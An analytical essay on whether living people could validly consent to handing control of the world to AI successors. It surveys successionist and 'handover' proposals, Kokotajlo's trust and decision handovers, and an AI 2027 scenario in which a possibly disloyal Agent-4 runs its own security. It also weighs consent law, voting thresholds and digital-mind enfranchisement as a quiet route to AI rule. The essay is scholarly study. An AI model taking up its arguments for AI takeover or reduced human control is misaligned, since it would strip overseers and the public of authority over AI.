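# Consent of Living People to a Voluntary Handover of the World to AI Successors

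## What would be handed over, and what consent means

In a voluntary handover of the world to AI successors, people would peacefully agree to transfer control over humanity's future to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A successor is an AI system, or a whole population of them, that takes humanity's place as either the main decision-maker or the main form of intelligent life. Successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable, or even good, if the successors were worthy of it. Nobody has attempted a voluntary handover, but the idea is older than the present AI industry and has recently been the subject of symposia, podcasts and public disputes between company executives.

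Most writing on the subject is about whether AI systems could deserve to take over from humans. Much less is about what the people alive at the time would have to agree to, and what would count as their agreement. Only that agreement distinguishes a peaceful handover from a bloodless conquest. Consent has a fairly exact meaning in medicine, law and moral philosophy, and it is always consent to something, so this section describes the proposals first.

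### The proposals

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to descend from human culture as children descend from their parents' bodies. People would live well off the machines' labour for a time and then, like old parents, fade away while the machines set out into the wider universe. The book treats this as natural, like children outliving their parents, which does not require the parents' permission.

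In his 2017 article "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that if we can build artificial creatures with better lives than ours, humanity should bring about its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. He thinks engineers may one day be able to do this, since they could give the creatures whatever traits they choose. His argument rests on the premise that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if it requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. A violent extinction would not meet that condition, because living people would lose everything. A gradual one, in which people live out their lives and have no children, might meet it, though how great a sacrifice childlessness is varies a good deal from person to person.

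Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises meetings on the idea, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor". According to a press report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, decide where life goes from here. In September 2025 he held a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether it was the best carrier. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans to die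 out because they thought systems trained on human text would keep the human spirit going. The reporter calls the view highly influential, but an invitation-only event cannot show how common it is, even inside the companies whose staff attended. Faggella told a dissenting former congressman that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Some eminent scientists share this attitude. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone, and that squandering the chance to seed a more diverse future would be a worse tragedy than losing the species, according to the notes for *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, returns to Moravec's comparison in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, asking whether parents would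 want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing.

In June 2026, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, made a more guarded case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). He proposes letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He argues that designers can give AIs more virtue than evolution gave people, that AIs will be far cleverer, and that they will decide fast enough for a period of very rapid technical change. The systems he has in mind do moral philosophy and revise their values when they meet a good argument. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of resources while the AIs direct the rest of the cosmos.

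He would wait to hand over the world until the AIs met six conditions: strong evidence that they are not scheming, an aptitude for philosophy, a willingness to keep changing their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions they would make, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes. None of these conditions requires that people agree to the handover. Most of the routes he sketches do involve some kind of assent, such as deals between parties who each expect the AIs to take their side, or a public that comes to see how serious its own moral errors are. But he also doubts that people have a right to the final say.

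*Against Against Handover*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, separates two views that critics tend to treat as one. Alexander says true successionists want AIs to take over and kill people or trample on their interests. "Handoverists", among whom he half counts himself, put human interests first and think that well-behaved AIs in positions of control might serve them. The division is useful, but it omits the case that matters most for consent, in which AIs replace humans without trampling on anyone because people have accepted the replacement. Shiller's argument falls under this case, and perhaps Faggella's does too.

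AI companies have begun to argue in public about handing power to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. The company disputed this, and Amodei called the charge absurd. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports his view that AI may drive cars, design drugs and write software from beginning to end, but that political decisions should stay with legitimate democratic processes. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone knows how to maintain that division. He finds no stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent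 systems, and he considers only one alternative no worse than a handover, which is not building such systems.

### Four things to give up

Consent needs to be at least as precise as Amodei's distinction, and preferably more so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control exists at different levels, so a group may lose it at a low level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule its operating theatres still decides which operations to offer.

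On that basis one can arrange what people might give up as a ladder of four rungs.

| Rung | What passes to AI systems | What people keep | Who would go this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Particular decisions | Choices inside a task, such as how to write a program | The goals, and the power to take the task back | Amodei |
| 2. The power to resist | Enough force, infrastructure or know-how to take over | Law-making, for as long as the AIs respect it | Alexander's "Kemalist AI" |
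| 3. Political and economic rule | The setting of law and the use of most resources | Private life, perhaps a reserved region | Bentham's Bulldog; Alexander's "President Claude" |
| 4. The continuation of humankind | The future of intelligent life | The rest of their own lives, at best | Moravec and Shiller; Faggella and Rees would accept it |

Alexander sets out five schemes, from weakest to strongest, and the first three show why the second and third rungs should be separate. Under "Kemalist AI", people still elect governments and pass laws, but AI soldiers replace human ones, and their designers make them loyal to democracy itself rather than to any particular person. If a president attempted a coup, the army would refuse to take part. Democracy already relies on human soldiers who believe in it, though Alexander admits that the AI version would be more final. "President Claude" is one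 rung higher. A constitutional amendment lets an AI stand for president, and voters choose it because it is wiser and more honest than the other candidates. The third scheme, the "Parliament of Angels", gives each citizen an AI representative that votes as she would if she had thousands of hours to study and negotiate. She can override it on any issue, so the scheme combines the subject matter of the third rung with the terms of the first.

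The second rung is the least familiar of the four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to isolate it in March 2026 by distinguishing two kinds of handover. In a *trust handover*, people give AI systems so much power that the systems could take over if they chose, and rely on them not to. In a *decision handover*, people let AI systems decide, legally or only in practice. Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who could not spot a security hole if the AI planted one in her code has handed over trust. If she also accepts whatever design the AI suggests after a two-second glance, she has handed over decisions.

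The large versions come from Kokotajlo's scenario. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help to run their own network security and are designing their replacement. If Agent-4 is disloyal, its makers have probably already lost control of the world, whatever they decide next. In another branch of the story, by July 2028, a loyal system obeys a human committee to the letter but negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own. The committee has stopped objecting because every earlier objection ended with its members persuaded that they were wrong. Kokotajlo compares this to a board choosing a chief executive, who may be honest and willing to leave when dismissed but still take the organisation somewhere the board never intended. Whether the AI is trustworthy therefore determines whether the first kind of handover happens, but not whether the second does.

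Readers of his draft raised a fair objection. Shareholders depend on employees who could, if they all acted together, wreck the company tomorrow, and hardly anyone would say that the shareholders had "handed over trust". Nor is anybody likely to experience a moment of doing so. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and asked for better terms. Part of what protects shareholders, though, is that employees are many, disagree with one another and have wages to lose. Thousands of copies of one AI system may not be divided in that way. The objection probably shows that the second rung has a blurred edge, which is awkward enough for consent, since people would need to know when they were being asked. ("Decision handover", for its part, covers the first rung when the decisions are small and the third when they steer a society.)

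The rungs are ordered by how much people have given up, and giving up more is not necessarily more dangerous. A society that let AIs govern but kept the means to dismiss them might well be safer than one that governed itself but could be overpowered by its own AI army. People can also reach a rung without anyone proposing it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which Dean Ball gives his own views and not the company's, describes firms that remove human managers because the managers slow the business down, until people have lost their primacy over commerce through competition alone.

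### What consent does

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong her. In 1996 the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote of its "moral magic". For example, a stranger who would otherwise be trespassing in a house is a guest if the owner lets him in.

*Mohr v. Williams*, a 1905 Minnesota case, illustrates the parts of consent. Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon examined both ears, decided that the left was worse, and operated on that one instead. Her family doctor was present and did not object, and the surgeon operated skilfully. Mohr sued for assault and battery, and the state's supreme court held that the operation was unlawful because she had not given him permission to operate on her left ear.

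The surgeon may well have been right about the ears, but that did not help him, because consent is different from a judgement that the act is good. Mohr could have believed his whole diagnosis and still refused. The same distinction applies to the proposals above. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs would decide better than people, which is like arguing that the surgeon is skilled. Faggella's definition comes closer to consent because it refers to what people would "gladly prefer", but the fact that someone would prefer a handover does not mean she has permitted it.

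Four conditions make consent valid. The first is competence, the ability to make the particular decision. Under English law, in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, this means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. If a fever had left Mohr unable to understand which ear was in question, her consent would have been invalid, but a refusal out of plain stubbornness would still have been valid.

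She also needs to know what the surgeon will do, what could go seriously wrong, and what else she might choose, including no treatment. How much he must tell her is disputed in medical law. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. If Mohr's surgeon had described a cleaning when he planned to cut out bone, she would have agreed to a procedure he never performed.

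The third condition is freedom to refuse. If a surgeon had locked the clinic door until Mohr signed, her signature would not have counted as consent. Illness also puts pressure on a patient, sometimes more than any threat would, yet most writers accept her consent because nobody made her ill in order to get it. It is not obvious whether an arms race, or a market that ruins anyone who declines to automate, is more like the locked door or the illness.

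Last, there must be a sign of agreement, such as a signature or a nod. Philosophers disagree about whether consent *is* the sign. Hurd locates consent in the person's state of mind, while Tom Dougherty, among others, thinks it requires communication. The second view is safer to work with for a handover, because anyone who acted on an agreement that several billion people had never expressed would be guessing.

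Consent also has a scope, which Mohr's surgeon exceeded. Permission to operate on one ear does not extend to the other, even when the same reasons apply to both. Likewise, agreeing to one rung of the ladder is not agreeing to the next. A citizen who lets an AI system read her scans and write her letters has not agreed to let AIs command the army, and a majority that votes for an AI president has not agreed to the end of the human species.

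Finally, the person may withdraw. Until the anaesthetic took hold, Mohr could have changed her mind without giving reasons. Once the surgeon had removed the small bones of her ear, she could forbid further work but could not get the bones back. Withdrawal also becomes harder further up the ladder. At the first rung, people can stop using the software. At the second, they can still refuse, but their refusal takes effect only if the AIs honour it. For the third, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handover should include a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which people could take power back. However, the summary of his interview with Forethought, the research group that hosted him, lists as an open question whether humanity should keep that option or "tie ourselves to the mast". At the fourth rung, withdrawal is impossible because no people remain.

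### The limit of one person's yes

Mohr could permit surgery on her own ear but not on her sister's, because a person can waive only the claims that she holds herself. Some steps towards AI succession stay within that limit. A comment on *Alignment and succession* describes someone who finds his own AI system so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that he prefers it to himself or to any children he might have, and lets it carry on as his descendant. Even if his choice is foolish, the future he gives away is largely his own.

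A handover, unlike his choice, would bind people who had not agreed to it. AI soldiers would guard the state for the citizens who voted against them too, and an AI government would make law for everyone living under it. Unless some territory were set apart for those who decline, no one could accept the second or third rung for herself alone. The difficulty is greatest at the fourth rung, even without violence. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat until the llamas, having become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. It objects to such an outcome however virtuous the llamas are, because its author wants humanity's actual descendants to inherit. On the other side, *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a human future to an AI one, but it still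 calls human extinction a moral disaster for everybody alive when it happens. Both accept that living people have something of their own to lose.

Suppose Mohr's ear could be cured only by a drug that the whole town had to drink. She is competent and well informed, nobody is pressuring her, and she signs the form. Her consent is fully valid, but it doesn't permit the surgeon to treat the man next door. If he refuses, either she stays ill or he is given the drug without valid consent, unless someone else has the authority to decide for him.

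## Everyone, a majority, or each person: whose agreement would count

If the whole town has to drink the drug that would cure Mohr's ear, the town needs a rule for what happens when some people agree and others refuse. It could require unanimity, so that one refusal stops the treatment. It could let a majority bind the rest, whether that means just over half of the voters or some larger share. Or it could let each resident refuse the drug for herself without stopping anyone else from taking it. For most medicine this last rule is the obvious choice, but it can't work for a drug that everyone has to drink.

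### Unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the best practical case for unanimity in *Finanztheoretische Untersuchungen*, his 1896 treatise on public finance. He reasoned that if a public project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of sharing the cost that leaves every taxpayer better off, and that all of them could therefore accept. If nobody can find one, either the project isn't worth the money or its supporters mean to make other people pay for it. Requiring unanimity stops them from doing that and makes them look for better terms. In a handover, it would oblige the people who expected to gain to find out what each refuser stood to lose and to offer something for it.

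In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau challenged the authority of a majority to decide for everyone. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had held that a people may give itself to a king. Rousseau asked in reply how a hundred men who want a master get the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He concluded that majority voting is itself a convention, so it presupposes that everyone agreed to it at least once. Citizens of a state can perhaps point to a constitution, though hardly any of them signed it. Humanity as a whole has nothing that close to a unanimous agreement. The United Nations Charter is an agreement between governments, and it does not let a majority of the human species decide for the rest.

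Unanimity among everyone alive is out of reach simply because there are so many people, about 8.3 billion. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others. The expected number of refusals is then 8.3, and the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of 8.3 billion, or about 1 in 4,000. For an even chance of no refusals, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in twelve billion. Real electorates refuse at far higher rates. If 1% refuse, that is 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany. If one person in a thousand ticks the wrong box, 8.3 million people who meant to agree will be counted as refusing. The assumption of independence is wrong, since families and congregations tend to refuse together, but no plausible correction would make unanimity achievable. An official result with no dissent usually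 suggests that the vote was not free, as in 1969, when hand-picked West Papuan delegates voted unanimously to stay under Indonesian rule.

Wicksell settled in practice for approximate unanimity, meaning a very large majority. Rousseau also relaxed his unanimity rule for decisions after the founding one. He wrote that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent the question, the smaller the required margin should be. These two maxims conflict in the case of a handover, which its advocates consider as grave and as urgent as a decision can be.

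### Majorities, simple and large

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from nearly the same premise as Rousseau but accepts majority rule much more readily. Locke writes in section 95 that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. But once some of them have agreed to form a community, they are one body, and a body has to move one way. He argues in section 96 that it must move where "the greater force" carries it, which is the consent of the majority.

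On its own this argument is weak, because it seems to derive a right from a fact about force. Locke gives a better one in sections 97 and 98. Someone who joined a community but stayed free to ignore every decision he disliked would not have joined it at all. And if a decision required everyone's consent, absences from the assembly due to illness and business would be enough to block it, even before anyone disagreed. Locke says such a society would not last beyond its first day.

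Under section 99, members give the majority only the power needed for the purposes that brought them together, and they may expressly agree to require a larger number. To argue that a parliament may install AI successors by majority vote, a follower of Locke would therefore have to show that people formed the state for purposes that include this. It isn't enough that the parliament may raise taxes by majority vote. At the scale of the species, the problem is Rousseau's again. Locke does say in section 128 that all mankind are one community under the law of nature, but people leave that community when they set up governments, and it has no assembly and no votes.

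In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed how a person would choose a voting rule before knowing what proposals will come up. Suppose the rule requires the agreement of *k* people out of *n*. Her expected losses from decisions that others take against her wishes, E(*k*), are highest when *k* is 1, since anyone could then act in everybody's name. They fall as *k* rises and reach zero at *k* = *n*, where she can block whatever would harm her. The cost of reaching a decision, D(*k*), consists of time, bargaining and missed opportunities. It rises with *k*, and very steeply near *n*, because when a proposal needs almost every vote, each voter can demand a lot in exchange for hers. The best rule minimizes E(*k*) + D(*k*). At that point, requiring one more person's agreement would add as much to the cost of deciding as it would take away from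 her expected losses.

Nothing special happens to either curve at one half. Buchanan and Tullock regarded simple majority as one possible rule among many, and they expected people to want something close to unanimity wherever a decision could hurt an individual badly, for example by changing basic rights of person or property. A handover raises both curves, because a person who is overruled could lose nearly everything and bargaining among billions of people might never end. The theory therefore gives the shape of the trade-off, but one would need to know the heights of the curves to work out what share of people must agree.

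Simple majority rule gives a person the lowest chance of being on the losing side when she has no idea how she will feel about future proposals. The political scientist Douglas Rae conjectured this, and Michael Taylor proved it in 1969. She loses when a proposal she opposes passes or one she supports fails. Under simple majority the losers are always the smaller group, so no other rule can do better on average. For example, if 60 voters in 100 favour a proposal, simple majority passes it and disappoints 40, whereas a two-thirds rule blocks it and disappoints 60. Someone equally likely to be any of these voters has a 40% chance of disappointment under simple majority and a 60% chance under the two-thirds rule.

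This reasoning counts every disappointment as equal. Let L be the loss to a person whom the vote overrules, and G the gain that a supporter misses if the vote blocks the proposal. If a share *s* of the voters is in favour, passing the proposal costs a randomly chosen person (1 − *s*)L on average, and blocking it costs her *s*G. Passing is better only when *s*G is greater than (1 − *s*)L, that is, when

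*s* > L / (L + G).

If L and G are equal, the threshold is one half, which is Rae and Taylor's result. The threshold rises as L grows.

| Loss from being overruled, compared with loss from being blocked | Share that must approve | Most people a passing vote could overrule, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 4.15 billion |
| Twice as large | 67% | 2.8 billion |
| 9 times | 90% | 830 million |
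| 99 times | 99% | 83 million |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 8.3 million |

On the first rung of the ladder, AI systems take over particular tasks and people can take them back. The two losses may be similar in size there, so an ordinary majority seems good enough. On the fourth rung, a refuser may lose the future of her family and of humanity, and a ratio of 99 doesn't seem excessive.

The formula is only as good as its estimates. Refusers have a motive to exaggerate L and supporters to exaggerate G, and no neutral party can measure either. The formula also uses averages, so small gains to enough people will outweigh catastrophic losses to a small group. It identifies the rule that would best serve an imaginary person who doesn't yet know what she will want, which is not consent in the strict sense. A real dissenter knows what she wants, and she may never have accepted that her loss can be set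 against a stranger's gain.

High thresholds have a drawback too. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changes of mind in the right direction. A 99% rule doesn't treat the options alike, because it favours leaving things as they are. For ordinary laws that is a defect, since an old law isn't good merely because it is old. The bias is easier to defend when people can reverse only one of the two answers. A "yes" at the fourth rung is permanent, but after a "no" supporters can ask again next year, so G is often only what is lost by waiting.

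Repeated votes make matters worse, because a proposal has to succeed only once. If each annual vote has a 10% chance of clearing the threshold, the chance that at least one of twenty clears it is 88%. Requiring the same result several times, some years apart, would make it much less likely that a proposal passes by luck.

### A veto over one's own fate

An individual veto avoids weighing one person's losses against another's gains. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a reason people might prefer it to any system of voting. They suggest that most of us would much rather have guaranteed power over our own life than a 10% chance of power over the lives of ten people. They conclude that power should stay widely spread after superintelligence arrives, at least enough that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives.

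In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the individual's veto was much more powerful. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament, by objecting. Because the Sejm treated the laws of a session as one package, his objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed. The *liberum veto* expressed the equality of the nobles, none of whom had to obey a law he had not accepted. In practice, rich magnates and foreign courts found it cheaper to bribe one deputy than to persuade an assembly, and Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the veto. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

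The veto didn't protect the country when it most needed protection. In 1773, when the neighbouring powers wanted the Sejm to ratify the first partition of Poland, its organisers convened it as a "confederated" session, in which the majority decided and no veto applied. A deputy named Tadeusz Rejtan tried to obstruct the session and failed. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 1791, and by the end of 1795 the Polish state was gone. For more than a century the veto had stopped reforms that might have strengthened the state, yet powerful people got around it as soon as they needed a decision. A human veto over AI successors might have the same two faults, particularly if the successors or their sponsors could change the procedure.

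In principle, letting each person refuse only for themselves differs from requiring everyone's agreement, because one refusal would not block the handover for others. But an AI government would rule everyone in its territory, so a person who could not move outside it could refuse for themselves only by blocking the handover for everyone.

If everyone must agree, any one person can hold out for better terms. Suppose a dam would bring a thousand villagers 1,000 dollars each and cost one farmer 50,000 dollars in flooded land. The dam is plainly worth building, and the villagers could pay the farmer twice his loss and still come out far ahead. But if they need his agreement, he can ask for nearly a million. If they need the agreement of two farmers, each can ask for nearly a million, and the dam may never be built even though some deal would have suited everyone. With several billion vetoes,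 the problem is much worse. Other people also can't tell whether someone who refuses is bargaining for better terms or sincerely opposes the plan.

Governments usually deal with a farmer who won't sell by taking the land and paying what a court thinks it is worth. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called this kind of arrangement a *liability rule* and distinguished it from a *property rule*. Under a property rule, a buyer must get the owner's consent at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, he may take the property without her consent if he pays a price set by someone else, so she cannot hold out.

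Some proposals about AI follow the liability rule without using the term. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still share the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefit if things go well. Their "Risk Compensation Principle" generalises this: policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially where the victims could not be fully compensated afterwards because they would be dead. The principle is humane and would do more for the girl than most existing policy. But it compensates her because nobody asked for her consent, so it could make a handover fairer to her without making it any more voluntary.

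A more ambitious idea is to make everyone's share so large that hardly anyone would want to hold out. The engineer Eric Drexler calls such futures "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to picture two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where whatever one gains the other loses. If the stock grows by 50%, a party that grabs nine-tenths of the new total still leaves its rival far worse off than before. If it grows by a factor of 1,000, even the remaining tenth is 100 times the original total.

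The effect is easy to check under the usual assumption that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two parties each start with half a unit of wealth. After growth by a factor of 1,000, an equal split multiplies each party's wealth by 1,000, which is about ten doublings. A party that seizes 90% gets 1,800 times its original wealth, or about 10.8 doublings, and its rival still ends up 200 times richer than at the start. The greedy party would therefore risk losing everything in a fight to gain less than one extra doubling. Compensation on this scale would also be cheap for whoever paid it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give every person an income of 40,000 dollars a year.

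In the talk, Drexler spoke of futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer, and in his 2024 article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the gains go to "(almost) everyone". The qualification matters because "almost" could leave out 83 million people. He also admits that wealth won't settle conflicts over status so easily, and that the wish for power over others remains a problem. His proposal is about getting rivals such as the United States military and the Chinese Communist Party to cooperate, and he doesn't present it as a way of agreeing on AI rule.

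Many objections to AI rule are not about wealth. Someone who thinks that people ought to govern themselves, or that God gave the earth to human beings, would lose something that income can't replace. Drexler says he is serious when he claims that the global poor could have their own orbital spacecraft, but this person might accept one and still refuse to consent to the handover.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a different argument against human vetoes. Giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play, he argues, and giving people a veto over the decisions of much wiser AIs would not improve those either. This is a good argument against having humans check every AI decision once the AIs are plainly better at making them. It is a poor argument against a veto on the handover itself, because a veto over one's own fate isn't meant to improve decisions.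 The amateur and Carlsen also both want to win the same game, while a person who refuses a handover may not want what it is meant to achieve.

### The people who would gain

A veto can also harm people who never agreed to the delay it causes. Someone dying of a disease that AI could cure loses something with every year of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how large that loss might be, counting only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it still raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than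 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. Bostrom's later models also let people wait while safety research lowers the risk, and they account for a preference for nearer years and a reluctance to gamble with one's life. The best delay in these models is usually between zero and a few years, and it is long mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes steady but slow progress. The models also show a conflict of interest, because the best launch date is, other things being equal, earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for people who are young and comfortable. An old person could lose her only chance at a longer life if a young person vetoed the launch, but the young person could lose sixty years of life if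 he were overruled.

This is a serious objection to any rule that lets a few people stop a launch. It also counts against a veto on a handover, but only if getting the cures requires transferring power. Bostrom's calculations are about launching a superintelligence, and he does not assume that people must give it political authority. If AI systems could design the medicines while people went on governing themselves, patients would lose nothing from a veto on the third or fourth rung. Mowshowitz, who sees no stable way for people to stay in charge of such systems, would presumably reply that launching them is the handover. In that case a veto would harm patients, but people who oppose the handover would also have more reason to use it.

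Bostrom compares the launch to heart surgery, where a patient accepts a danger now to escape a greater one later. But the patient decides for himself, and his neighbours do not die if the operation fails, so the comparison supports a handover only for those who choose it.

A person's life expectancy does not show whether she would consent. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that people's stated preferences need not follow the interests he calculates, since an old man may care more about his grandchild than about himself. He also says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and predicted that people would still quote it as an argument for speed. The reply was that the stance behind the calculation, which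 considers only benefits and harms to existing people, was one component of a fuller view and not one the respondent would endorse all things considered.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and under Bostrom's simple model he should accept enormous risks at that age, but he worries that AI may prevent him from reaching 65.

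Bostrom cites a study in which people misjudged what others wanted. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. The study supports Bostrom's point that old people value staying alive, but it is also a reason to ask the dying what they want instead of deciding their votes based on what they ought to prefer.

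### Who belongs to the electorate

A 99% rule needs to specify 99% of whom. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings made the general point in 1956, when colonies were voting on their futures: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." No vote can settle this on its own, because the vote would itself need an electorate.

Children are the largest group whose standing is in doubt. About 2.4 billion people, close to three in ten, are under 18, and they would live longest with the result. Waiting for them to grow up would not help, because other children would have been born by then. Scotland let 16-year-olds vote on independence in 2014, and the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should cast votes for their children, but neither idea would let a baby take part in the decision. Medicine allows parents to consent to treatment that a child needs, but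 it is much more cautious about procedures she could never undo. In a 1987 English case about the sterilisation of a girl of 17, Lord Templeman said that only a High Court judge should be able to authorise such an operation on anyone under 18. By that standard, parents could perhaps agree on a child's behalf to the lower rungs of the ladder, but it is hard to see how they could agree to the fourth.

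Agreement could be counted by state or by person. If each state has one vote, the 97 least populous members of the United Nations make up a majority of its 193, though they have less than a twentieth of the world's people. If each person has one vote, India and China together have more than a third of the total, and under a 99% rule nearly twenty countries are each large enough to block a handover if all their citizens refuse. Federal countries have often required both kinds of majority. Switzerland changes its constitution only if most voters and most cantons agree, and Australia has a similar rule for its states. A handover could also require both, though this would add to the number of possible vetoes. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under that rule, any one of those five governments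 could block a handover, and no other government could do so alone.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, are the hardest group to decide about, because their makers can copy them. Bostrom and colleagues set out a trilemma for a democracy that comes to regard some AI systems as persons. It can deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new ones, or let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies, since copies of one mind may well vote alike. Thirteen doublings would turn a million AI voters into more than eight billion, which is more than all the adults now alive. If digital voters outnumbered human voters by more than 99 to one, they could meet even a 99% threshold with every human opposed.

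Giving AIs the vote could therefore amount to a handover, without anyone proposing an AI president or a transfer of sovereignty. A legislature would extend the franchise as a matter of fairness, as legislatures have done before, and AIs would then gain control through ordinary elections. Bentham's Bulldog recommends this as one of the more promising routes. He writes that digital minds could be so numerous that political rights would eventually lead to their making nearly all decisions, and he thinks this fits the liberal tradition of giving rights to beings whose welfare matters.

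He replies to the complaint that humans would lose their say by arguing that refusing AIs the vote also disenfranchises. If almost every future mind is digital, a rule that keeps humans in charge excludes almost everybody. He adds that humans already stop children from voting, and few people think that unjust. He also thinks a handover could help billions of beings for every person who lost influence.

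The comparison with children is the weakest part of this, because children get the vote when they grow up, while a human minority among trillions of digital voters would stay a minority for good. The main reply is stronger: if digital minds exist, can suffer, and have to live under laws they did not make, a "humans only" rule is hard to defend to them. But that reply depends on their existing, and declining to create a trillion AI voters doesn't take the vote away from anyone. Bentham's Bulldog says that disenfranchisement is the only way to prevent a handover "in a world of very numerous digital minds", but people could still decide not to bring about such a world. That is the second horn of the trilemma, and it seems to me the least bad of the three for those who want human consent to mean something. They would have to act while the numbers were still small, because a company that had already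 made ten billion sentient systems would have a real moral claim when it asked for their enfranchisement, even though it had created the grounds for that claim itself.

Digital minds could also be given votes without letting copying decide elections. Bostrom and colleagues describe a scheme in which votes are inherited. People who can vote now, and their existing children when they come of age, form the initial electorate. Anyone who creates a new being entitled to vote, whether a baby or a digital copy, splits her own vote with it, so the total for each "clan" never changes. Political power could then pass to AIs only as fast as individual voters chose to share theirs, which brings the scheme closer to person-by-person consent than any referendum. The scheme would also penalise people for having children. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving more votes to minds that run faster.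 This would remove the advantage of making many slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds rich enough to afford fast hardware.

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, has faced a milder version of this problem. The indigenous Kanak people feared that settlers from France would outvote them on independence, so the agreements that led to the referendums of 2018 to 2021 restricted the electorate, generally requiring twenty years' residence from people without older ties to the territory. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights had upheld a similar ten-year requirement for elections to the local congress. The negotiators accepted that recent settlers were persons with interests at stake, but thought that arriving in large numbers should not give newcomers the power to decide who would rule. By the same principle, a society could protect digital minds by law and let them vote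 on most things, but reserve the handover question for an electorate fixed in advance.

If the human electorate decides whether to admit digital minds on equal terms, that vote should require as much agreement as the outcome it will bring about. Otherwise, a legislature could admit them with 51% support, as a routine voting reform, and so complete a handover that would have needed 99% if proposed openly.

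## What living people have been asked so far

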